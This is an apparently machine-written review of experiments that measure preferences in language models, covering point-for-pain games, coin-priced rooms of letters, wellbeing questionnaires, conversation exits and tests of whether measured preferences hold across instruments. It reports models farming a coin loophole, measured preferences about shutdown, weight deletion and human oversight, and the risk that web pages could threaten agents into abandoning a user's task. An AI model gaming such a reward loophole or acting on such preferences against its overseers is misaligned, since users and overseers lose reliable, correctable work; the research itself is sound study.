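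| Model | Pain, numbers | Pain, words | Pleasure, numbers | Pleasure, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | Switched | Switched | Switched | Switched |
| GPT-4o | Switched | No clear switch | Switched | Switched |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Switched | Switched | Took the points | Took the points |
| GPT-4o mini | Mostly avoided pain at every level | Avoided pain | No clear switch | Switched |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, PaLM 2 | Avoided pain | Avoided pain | Took the points | Took the points |
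| Llama 3.1 405B | No clear switch | Took the points | No clear switch | Took the points |

Some of the results for pain and pleasure described in words look like misunderstandings. Command R+ gave up the point to avoid "extremely intense" pain but took it again when the pain was "excruciating". Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs with "extremely intense" pleasure but in only 17 of 50 with "exhilarating" pleasure, which was meant to be stronger. Keeling and colleagues suspect that the models didn't rank the phrases in the intended order.

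They also suspect that safety training explains why some models avoided even the mildest pain. Claude 3 Opus explained one refusal by saying it wouldn't encourage self-harm, even hypothetically. A model that always avoids pain might still distinguish mild from severe pain, but if it follows a trained rule in every case, its choices can't show this.

An obvious objection is that the models only read the word "pain", whereas the crabs received an electric current. People in human writing give up more to avoid worse pain, so a model could produce a clear switching point by continuing the text as a person would. Keeling and colleagues accept that this is possible, since a model might represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it. They conclude that their results don't make any of the models a candidate for sentience, only a priority for further research.

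That conclusion seems right, because a model that imitated someone weighing pain against points would also have to weigh them to do it well. The game can show that a model responds to the pain's intensity in an orderly way, but not why.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson (2025) used threats and rewards more relevant to an AI system, such as shutdown, deletion, restrictions on its abilities and leisure time. The study tested eight models on six kinds of trade-off, giving 48 combinations. In 23 of them, the model's choices depended on the intensity of the threat or reward, far more than the two or three expected by chance at the usual significance level. But only 15 had a switching point within the range tested, and Mikaelson classed only 5 as coherent. Shutdown is a more realistic threat than pain because a model can be shut down, but the experiment only described it.

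### A switching point of 30

Suppose a model would rather write a poem than tidy a spreadsheet. The evaluator offers points for both and gradually raises the payment for the spreadsheet. The model keeps choosing the poem until the spreadsheet pays 30 points more. If d is the poem's lead in utility when both tasks pay the same, v is the weight the model gives to one point, and m is the extra payment for the spreadsheet, then

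$$P(\text{poem}) = \sigma(d - vm), \qquad m^{*} = \frac{d}{v}$$

The switching point m* is 30, but that only fixes the ratio of d to v. With d = 3 and v = 0.1, the model chooses the poem 95% of the time at equal pay and 5% of the time when the spreadsheet pays 60 points more. With d = 0.6 and v = 0.02, those figures are 65% and 35%. The second version has the same switching point but responds much less to both the task and the points, so the evaluator should report the slope as well.

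If people were choosing and the points were pounds, 30 would be a price. It would measure how much they would give up of the other things money buys for the poem. Points that exist only in the prompt buy nothing. If the model gave them no weight, v would be zero and it would never switch. Since it does switch, something in the prompt must have made it act as if points mattered, perhaps an instruction to earn as many as possible. The number 30 then reflects the pull of the task relative to the pull of that instruction. If a more forceful instruction doubled v, the switching point would drop to 15, even though the model's attitude to poems hadn't changed.

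Comparisons within the same prompt are more informative. If the model switches from a crossword to the spreadsheet for 10 extra points, and from the poem to the spreadsheet for 30, its preference for the poem over the spreadsheet is three times as strong as its preference for the crossword over the spreadsheet, whatever a point is worth. This holds only if the model gives every point the same weight, which the evaluator can test by changing the units. If ten new points are worth one old point, the model should give up the poem at 300. If it still gives it up at about 30, it is reacting to the number itself.

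When the goal is to predict behaviour, there is a good argument that it doesn't matter whether the points are worth anything, because a consistent trade-off is predictive either way. Keeling and colleagues point out that malicious users could exploit a model's sensitivity to threatened pain or promised pleasure. If a web page can make an agent abandon its user's task by threatening it with pain, the developer has a problem whether or not the agent can feel anything.

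But before relying on a pattern found in one game, researchers have to test it in other situations. GPT-4o's clear switch on the numbered pain scale disappeared when words replaced the numbers. Zhou and Ackerman's fitted utilities predicted further choices very well but did not predict effort at all. Accurate prediction is also not enough for research on welfare. The values that a chess program assigns to its pieces predict its moves very well, but few people would conclude that the program suffers when it loses a piece.

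### Letters, rooms and coins

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, compared what models said they liked with what they did when they could move around. Tagliabue and Dung first asked three Anthropic models what they would like to talk about, using three wordings of the question and collecting 100 replies to each. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly named consciousness and understanding when asked for their top choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often named AI, but its answers varied more when the question offered "complete freedom".

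The researchers then built a virtual corridor with four rooms, each containing 20 letters addressed to the model. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and disparaging remarks about the model. After a tour with a short preview of every letter, the model could enter a room, read and answer a letter, return to the corridor, or wait and think. The team shuffled the rooms and letters between sessions and ran ten sessions per model under each of three conditions.

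In the first condition, the model could move between rooms for free. In the second, the model was told after four letters that it had 200 coins and that entering a room would now cost 20 coins for its favourite topics, 10 for coding or repetitive tasks, and 2 for criticism. In the third, also after four letters, the model began to earn coins for entering a room, from 2 for its favourite topics to 20 for criticism. The table shows the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room. An even split would be 25%.

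| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

Without coins, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 acted in line with what they had said, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not. Adding prices halved Sonnet 4's share, which left little of its preference. Opus 4's smaller declines could be due to chance, since each condition had only ten sessions. Tagliabue and Dung interpret the results as evidence of coherent preferences in Opus 4 and as mixed evidence for the other two models.

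The prices are a weak test, however, because they barely forced a model to give anything up. Opus 4 had at least 128 of its 200 coins left in every session with a recorded balance. One entry fee also covered every letter in the room, which Sonnet 4 failed to understand. Opus 4 sometimes behaved as if it had run out of money when it had plenty. The researchers never said what the coins were for, and acknowledge that this may be a design flaw. A model with no use for coins has no reason to save them, so Opus 4 may have given up nothing by continuing to choose the expensive room.

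The rewards had a bigger effect, partly because of a loophole that let a model earn coins each time it entered a room, even if it read nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went in and out of the room with the critical letters and collected 1,150 coins per session on average, about ten times as many as Opus 4 earned in sessions twice as long. Sonnet 4 read more critical letters (4.6 on average) than letters on its favourite topics (2.5). In one session, Opus 4 wrote that it had to resist the temptation to accumulate coins, and spent most of the remaining time in the corridor.

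Coins with no stated use were therefore enough to redirect two of the three models. The models may have treated any running total as a score to maximise, since many games and training tasks work that way. In that case, the experiment tested a preference for topics against a habit of maximising scores, and the habit was usually stronger in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### A questionnaire that changed with the wording

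Tagliabue and Dung also gave models a psychological questionnaire that measures human wellbeing. Its 42 statements cover areas such as autonomy, personal growth and purpose in life, and respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 7. Half of the statements are worded so that agreement indicates lower wellbeing, so the scorer reverses those ratings before adding up a total between 42 and 294. The researchers adapted the statements for AI systems and presented each one in a new conversation. Most of the commercial models they tried refused up to 80–100% of the time, so they used the three Claude models and Hermes 3, an open model based on Llama.

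They repeated the questionnaire about 20 times with the plain prompt and about 20 times with each of five additions. Three additions were about format, such as putting a flower emoji after every word. The fourth had the model first rate a fictional conversation between two people who doubt themselves, and the fifth told the model that it disliked cats.

| Model | Plain prompt | Lowest average with an addition | Highest average with an addition |
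|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 178 | 194 (mathematical symbols) | 204 (code format) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 170 | 172 (mathematical symbols) | 202 (fictional conversation) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 210 | 194 (mathematical symbols) | 253 (fictional conversation) |
| Hermes 3 | 161 | 155 (dislike of cats) | 183 (flower emojis) |

Repeated runs with the same prompt usually differed by only a few points, but adding something irrelevant to the prompt could move the average by more than 40 points. Asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its reported wellbeing by 26 points. The questionnaire therefore doesn't measure a single stable level of wellbeing in these models.

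Tagliabue and Dung were struck that the model's answers within each condition were consistent, even though it gave each one without seeing the others. But a model that answered "neither agree nor disagree" every time would also be perfectly consistent, and would score 168. With the plain prompt, three of the four models averaged within ten points of 168. They warn that models trained to express uncertainty about themselves may choose answers nearer the middle of the scale. This could explain much of those three models' consistency, but not Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 210.

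### Tasks that the model then has to do

Instead of using invented currencies, evaluators can make a model's choice determine the work it has to do. Wang and colleagues did this by having models start the tasks they chose, so a model that chose to sort 160 words instead of 80 had more work to do. Economists do something similar when they pay people according to one of their answers, so that a careless or dishonest answer can lose them money.

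The same study included professional tasks from 44 occupations. Models generally preferred scientific and technical work and avoided real estate, but they agreed less about these tasks than about everyday questions, with two models' rankings typically correlating at 0.5–0.6 for the tasks and 0.79 for the questions. Among the questions, high potential to help the asker added 204 Elo points, so a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar baseline question about 76% of the time. It would choose an obscene question over the baseline about one time in fifteen.

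These choices have real consequences, because the model does one task and not the other, but this doesn't show that extra work is a burden to it. People avoid long tasks because they get tired and have other things to do, and neither reason obviously applies to a model. Models shortened tedious tasks more often than creative ones, which is better evidence because a general habit of writing less would have affected both.

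Since 2025, Anthropic has published tests of task choice in its system cards, the reports that accompany its new models. *The Assistant's Ideal Self* (2026) lists task preferences among the welfare assessments in the Claude 4 card, along with conversations between copies of the model, monitoring for signs of distress or contentment, and the option to end a conversation. Wang and colleagues note that the Claude cards cover only Anthropic's models and only five features of a task: how helpful, harmless, difficult and urgent it is, and how much independence it allows.

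In a later, larger test, Anthropic compared 3,600 artificial tasks in pairs, according to *Task Preferences*, a page of unofficial notes on the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty were the best predictors of choice in every model. Of the models tested, Mythos Preview's choices correlated most strongly with difficulty, and it was the first to show a statistically significant preference for tasks that allowed more independence. The results for helpfulness and harmlessness are unsurprising because training directly rewards both. The preference for difficult tasks and independence is harder to explain this way, although training on long agent tasks might produce it.

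*Section 5*, from the same notes, adds that Mythos Preview's expressed preferences correlated with representations of emotion inside the model. This evidence is useful because it doesn't rely on the model's words alone. But a request to plan an attack might activate a representation of fear simply because the text is about something frightening, and the model might decline for a separate reason.

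Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) reports that Sonnet 5, unlike earlier models, showed no aversion to tasks worded in a cold or contemptuous way, and that it was more willing than they were to trade helpfulness for changes aimed at its own welfare. Preferences can evidently shift between versions, so an evaluator can't assume that an old result still applies. The welfare trade also has more at stake than a game with points, because Anthropic can make such changes, but the model makes a real sacrifice only if it has some reason to expect that Anthropic will make them.

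Outsiders have questioned how much such assessments reveal when the company that publishes them also trains the model. In *Opus 4.8 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi thinks that Claude Opus 4.7 gave approved answers about its preferences and experiences, and warns against optimising a model for the wellbeing it expresses. This criticism applies most directly to interviews, but it also applies to a lesser degree to choices between tasks, because the same training shapes them.

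### Leaving the conversation

Letting a model end a conversation also gives it a choice with a real effect. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) tested three ways for a model to leave. The model could call a tool, write a set phrase, or answer a question, inserted after its reply, about whether it wanted to leave. Three open models continued real conversations that people had held with other chatbots. They left between 0.28% and 32% of these conversations, depending on the model and the exit method.

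Those rates are probably too high. Models left more often when the earlier replies came from a different model, which may have inflated the rates up to fourfold. The direct question also had a false positive rate of about 22%. After correcting for both, Ensign and colleagues estimated that models would leave 0.06–7% of real conversations. That range is very wide, and the same model often left different conversations depending on which of the three forms of exit it was given. Rewording one form mostly changed how often a model left, and had less effect on the kinds of conversation it left.

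Many of the exits followed abuse or harmful requests, but models also left when users asked them to role-play or described something disgusting. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out its mistake, and wrote that it no longer trusted itself to give accurate information. This could reflect something like discouragement, or a learned rule to stop when it can't answer reliably.

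A model may leave a conversation even when it would not refuse the request, so an evaluator who counts only refusals would miss some of the cases in which models leave. This happened in up to 13% of the real conversations. Jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less but leave more. On a set of 1,630 test prompts, they raised the estimated share of cases in which these models complied and still left from at most 2% to as much as 34%.

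The exit rates measure how often a model leaves, but not how much it would give up to leave, because leaving required no sacrifice. An evaluator could test this by making the model finish a tedious task before it can exit, then lengthening the task until the model stays. Anthropic's exit tool for Claude Opus 4 has somewhat similar requirements. According to Ensign and colleagues, the model may use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the user and an explicit warning, and never when someone may be at risk of self-harm. These rules protect users, but they also mean that a model that rarely uses the tool may be following instructions rather than willing to stay.

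## Checking whether a measured preference holds up

An evaluator can check whether a measured preference holds up by repeating the question, rewording it, changing the reply format, using a different type of test (such as a forced choice or a game with points), and testing whether the result predicts a choice the model hasn't made yet. A failure means something different at each step.

### Repeating and rewording the question

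If a model picks task A over task B in 11 of 20 identical trials, any preference it has is too weak to distinguish from chance in those trials. The evaluator must sample replies according to the model's probabilities. If the evaluator always takes the most probable reply instead, a model that gives A a probability of 51% will pick A every time.

Passing this check shows only that one prompt produces a steady answer. If rewording the question changes the answer, the answer may depend on features of the text unrelated to the options, or the new wording may have changed the question's meaning, as the critic's rewriting of the malaria question did. The clearest tests therefore make changes that couldn't matter to anybody's values, such as listing the possible answers in reverse order.

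Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested how question format affects models' answers to surveys of cultural values. They gave five models 180 questions from international opinion polls, reversing the order of the answer options in some versions and asking for the text of the answer instead of its number in others. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's answers vary between countries with a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than that, so two evaluators using different formats could easily match the same model to different countries.

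The same team had the models judge 600 pairs of job application letters. GPT-4o had rewritten the letters so that the two in each pair expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. A coach could reasonably judge a letter differently from an employer, so the effect of answer order is better evidence of instability than the effect of the roles, though Khan and colleagues consider the roles a trivial change.

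### Letting the model decline to choose

If a result holds when the question is reworded but not when the reply format changes, the format may have created or exaggerated the preference. In the twelve-task experiment described earlier, *Do LLMs have stable preferences*, the size of some ratings changed in this way. The free answers also contained information missing from the forced ones. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused one pair of harmful tasks and wrote that the request was designed to test whether it would cooperate.

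A forced choice produces an answer even from an indifferent model. Khan and colleagues re-examined the claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives differently by country. On a four-point scale with no midpoint, GPT-4o favoured some of the 11 countries over others. When the researchers added a midpoint labelled "no preference", GPT-4o chose it in every comparison.

GPT-4o may be indifferent, or it may have learned to answer "no preference" when asked about the value of lives. Forced choices can help distinguish these explanations. If the model is indifferent, its choices should change with the order and wording of the options, but if it has an unstated tendency to favor certain countries, it should keep choosing them despite those changes. An evaluator therefore needs both forced choices and a format that allows "no preference", and should report how often the model declined to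 choose.

### Stated values and choices in particular cases

Asking a model about a value in general and asking it to decide a case are two different instruments. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, wrote 23 general questions, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each to the models in ten paraphrases. They then described particular cases. In one, a self-driving car can swerve away from five pedestrians and hit one other person, and in a variant it would hit two. Their simplest measure is

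$$D = |P(A \mid \text{context}) - P(A)|$$

where P(A) is the share of paraphrases in which the model endorses principle A, and P(A | context) is the share of cases in which it makes the choice that fits A. The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model that endorsed a principle in 90% of the paraphrases and deviated by 0.37 would follow it in only 53% of the cases.

Part of this gap could be chance, because D can't be negative. A model that answered at random would have an average D of about 0.18 with ten answers of each kind. The two questions in some pairs also test different things. One general question is whether people put looks before money when choosing a partner, a factual question about people. The matching case tells the model that it is Peter, who earns $80,000 a year, and asks which of two women he likes. Nottingham, in *Lit review stated vs revealed preferences*,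 objects to giving the model a human identity in this way, and to treating a forced choice between "he" and "she" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov et al., 2026) compared the stated values of 24 models with their choices. To measure stated values, the researchers took 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and protection, and asked the models which value in each pair should take priority when the two conflict, using five wordings of the question. To measure choices, they gave the models 3,000 moral dilemmas, each with two possible actions. A language model had labelled the values that support each action. Choosing an action counted as a win for its values and a loss for the other action's values, and the researchers used these results to calculate an Elo rating for each value.

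This produces two rankings of the 16 values for each model. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well they agree:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here d_i is the difference between the two ranks of value i, and n is the number of values. Identical rankings give 1, exactly opposite ones give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. With 16 values, a ρ of 0.2 corresponds to a typical difference of about six places, and a ρ of 0.7 to between three and four.

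The team varied whether the model could also answer "equal" or "depends". The last column of the table shows how strongly ρ was related to general capability across the 16 models with a capability score.

| Stated values | Dilemmas | ρ between stated values and choices | Correlation of ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B | −0.20 |
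| "Equal" or "depends" allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B | 0.58 |
| "Equal" or "depends" allowed | "Equal" or "depends" allowed | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 |

When the models could decline to rank two values, they did so in 48% to 100% of the stated comparisons. Mahajan and colleagues excluded those replies, and the ranking built from the rest agreed much better with each model's forced choices in the dilemmas. A low correlation under forced choice can therefore come from requiring a ranking where the model had no preference. The link with capability is tentative because it appeared in only one of the three configurations and was not significant (p = 0.11) when the team used an ordinary correlation instead of a rank correlation.

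The low correlations in the last configuration could result from too little data, so they don't show that models contradict their stated values. Mahajan and colleagues excluded only models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, so as few as 30 of the 3,000 dilemmas could determine a model's ranking of 16 values. With so little data, the correlation would be near zero even if the model's few firm choices followed its stated values. They call the correlation an unreliable summary in this case. They also always took the model's most probable reply, so a 51% tendency counted as much as a 99% one.

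Finally, the team tried to close the gap with a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The prompt contained the model's stated ranking and told the model to always follow the higher-ranked value. A few small models, including Ministral-3B and Gemma-3-4B, became somewhat more consistent with their stated values, but many models became less consistent, including all the Claude models. Earlier research had found that such prompts improved agreement by about 23% with three values and 4% with six. A strict ranking is also a poor rule for dilemmas because it treats a trivial breach of the first value as worse than a disaster for the second, so a model that considered the stakes would often depart from it.

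### Fifteen outcomes through five instruments

The preference studies described so far mostly used different outcomes, models and instruments, so their disagreements could come from any of the three. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the outcomes and models the same and varied only the instrument. All 15 outcomes bear on the possible welfare of models, and they include shutdown, losing memory between conversations, and being free to leave a distressing conversation. Hung presented every outcome to eight models in five prompt formats, five times each, which produced 11,400 scored responses.

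Hung used five formats. One was a forced choice between two outcomes, taken from Mazeika and colleagues. Two were games in which the model gives up points to avoid or obtain an outcome. The game from Mikaelson gave intensities as numbers, and the one adapted from Keeling and colleagues gave them in words. Another format asked the model directly how much of one outcome was worth a given amount of another, and the last asked it to predict its own next choice.

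Hung put the scores on a common scale and used generalisability theory, a method that divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources.

| Source of variation | Share of the total |
|---|---|
| Repeats of the same question | 31.1% |
| Effects of the instrument on the ranking of outcomes that all the models share | 29.7% |
| Effects of the instrument on the ranking that differ from model to model | 18.6% |
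| A ranking common to all models and all instruments | 17.9% |
| A model's own ranking, constant across instruments | 2.7% |

Only 2.7% of the variation comes from differences between models that hold across instruments, which is what an evaluator would want to report as a particular model's own preferences. Another 18.6% also differs between models but changes with the instrument. Hung's main figure, 87.6%, is the instrument-dependent share of the two combined. Random error alone would produce some apparent dependence, so Hung simulated 200 studies in which the instrument had no effect. The share averaged 27.8% in these simulations and reached at most 44.2%, so chance doesn't explain the result.

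The figure covers only differences between models. The models also shared a ranking that held across instruments, which accounts for 17.9% of the variation. A larger share, 29.7%, comes from rankings that the models shared but that changed with the instrument.

The same numbers show how much evidence a reliable result would need. The generalisability coefficient is the share of the variation in a model's measured ranking that new instruments and new repeats should reproduce:

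$$G = \frac{V_{\text{own}}}{V_{\text{own}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{instr}}}{n_i} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rep}}}{n_i n_r}}$$

V_own is the variation from a model's own constant ranking, V_instr is the variation from instrument effects that differ between models, and V_rep is the variation between repeats. The numbers of instruments and repeats are n_i and n_r. With five of each, G was 0.348. With one of each, it would be 0.051. Doubling the instruments would raise G to 0.516, but doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.378, because repeats shrink only the V_rep term. Reaching 0.80, a common standard for decisions about individual cases, would take about 38 instruments.

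Hung also compared the average rankings from different instruments. Rankings from the forced choice and from the prediction of a forced choice correlated at 0.99, so the two are practically the same instrument. Those from the two games with points correlated at 0.86. But the forced-choice rankings correlated at only 0.01 with those from the numbered game and −0.29 with those from the verbal one.

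These last two figures are less damaging than they look. With 15 outcomes, the 95% confidence interval around 0.01 runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so moderate agreement is still possible. The scales in the games also aren't comparable between outcomes. Level 3 on the criticism scale needn't be as bad as level 3 on the scale for likelihood of shutdown, so a model with perfectly stable preferences could rank the outcomes differently in a game and in a forced choice. This is a weaker objection to the 87.6%, because a mismatch that affected every model alike would be counted among the effects that the models share.

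Some preferences held up much better than others. Hung calculated G separately for each outcome and got 0.894 for human oversight, 0.769 for criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. G was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing conversation. A zero means that there were no consistent differences between models across the five instruments. This could happen if all the models had the same preference, so it doesn't show that they are indifferent. That explanation seems unlikely for weight deletion, because the differences between models varied more from one instrument to another than they did for any other outcome.

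The main analysis covers only five of the eight models, because the method needs a score in every cell and Claude, Llama and Hermes had missing scores. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers to only 63.3% of the questions and answered zero to every exchange-rate question that Hung could score. The results therefore do not support reliable conclusions about Claude, although Anthropic has promised to interview its models about their preferences before retiring them.

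Hung worked alone during a short research event and did not build the planned behavioural test, which would have been like Tagliabue and Dung's corridor of letters. Each instrument also had only one version, so some apparent differences between instruments may be differences in wording. The negative correlation might even come from an error of direction in the verbal game, since Hung had to write the favourable half of its wording.

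### Predicting a new choice

The last check is whether the measured preference predicts something new. A preference can easily pass if the new questions are of the same kind as those used to measure it. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted predicted answers to such questions but didn't predict effort. A scale that fails in this way summarises answers to one type of question and doesn't describe a tendency that guides other behaviour.

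A stricter test is to predict the answers to one type of question from the answers to another. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* does this with two questions about money. The first asks for the most a person would pay for a single item. The second presents two items with prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between them. If a single set of dollar values U lies behind the answers, then for item x at price p and item y at price q, the change should be

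$$r = [U(y) - q] - [U(x) - p]$$

Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $450 for one that costs $320. The traveller would then gain $100 from the first flight and $130 from the second, so the second could cost $30 more before the traveller stopped preferring it. Suppose the model is also asked directly how much the second flight's price would have to change for the traveller to find the two equally good. If its answer is a $20 cut, the two methods recommend different flights.

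The researchers asked six models questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times to average out the randomness. They divided the questions into nine groups and looked for the set of values that fitted each group best. For five of the models, no set of values fitted any of the groups within the margin of error. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the same was true of four of the nine groups.

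The typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in one to six of 48 comparisons, depending on the model. A program that only picks a flight would seldom choose wrongly because of these errors, but one that sets a maximum bid for a hotel room could be far off.

The model in this study answered on behalf of a person, so the failures show only that its estimates of somebody else's preferences are inconsistent. That could be true whether or not the model has stable preferences of its own. People's answers about what they would pay also change with the question, and the researchers had no human answers to compare with the model's.

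### No preference, or one that depends on the context

When two measurements disagree, the model may have no stable preference, or it may have one that depends on the context. People's preferences often depend on context too. In experiments from the 1970s, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people two bets, one with a likely small win and one with an unlikely large win. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second.

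*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, a blog post about a preregistered experiment, reports the same pattern in four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. A model's choice and its prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. The 48.4% rate alone doesn't rule out chance, since random choices and prices would disagree half the time. But chance should make both kinds of disagreement about equally common. At the lowest settings, the human pattern of choosing the safer gamble but pricing the riskier one higher made up 38.9 of the 48.4 points, and the opposite pattern only 9.5. The models also made few such errors when one gamble was plainly better than the other.

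One explanation is that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning, while pricing draws attention to the amount. Another is that the models recognised a famous experiment and reproduced its result. Testing them on gambles that don't resemble the originals would help to distinguish between these explanations.

A change in choices across contexts can establish a context-dependent preference only if the feature that changes the choice could affect the value of the options, as the number of people in a car's path could. A regular pattern isn't enough, because a habit of picking the first option is regular too. The order of answers on a list doesn't affect their value, so the order effect that Khan and colleagues found is evidence against a stable preference. Many of the shifts that Gu and colleagues found could reflect either a context-dependent preference or the lack of a stable one.

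Rewording the question within each context would provide better evidence. Suppose a model chooses A over B in 80% of forced choices but in only 20% of games with points, and the evaluator writes ten versions of each test. If the model chooses A 70% to 90% of the time in every forced-choice version and 10% to 30% of the time in every game, its preference depends on the context in a stable way. If the results for each test range from 5% to 95% across versions, the averages mostly reflect which wordings the evaluator happened to write. Hung's data can't show which of these is the case, because each instrument had only one version. The effects of the instrument persisted across five repeats, which rules out purely random answers but not a reaction to one particular phrase.

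A context-dependent preference should also be predictable in contexts the evaluator hasn't tried. Gu and colleagues suggest that a model infers a guiding principle from each situation, and that small changes in the situation can bring out a different one. If they're right, an evaluator should be able to name the features that bring out each principle, write down a prediction and test it on new cases.

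Mistakes complicate the comparison, because a model can have a stable preference and still miscalculate which option satisfies it. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) is designed to separate preferences from mistakes. It estimates preferences once from fifteen choice tasks and once from strategic games, expresses both estimates in the same terms, and fits separate parameters for imperfect decisions. If the two estimates agreed after this correction, the earlier disagreement would have come from mistakes in acting on a stable preference.

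Whether a measured preference holds up probably depends on the preference. In Hung's study, the models still differed over human oversight when measured with a different instrument, so neither instability nor context explains those differences. The evidence that GPT-4o has a stable ranking of lives by country is weak, because the ranking disappeared when the model could answer "no preference".
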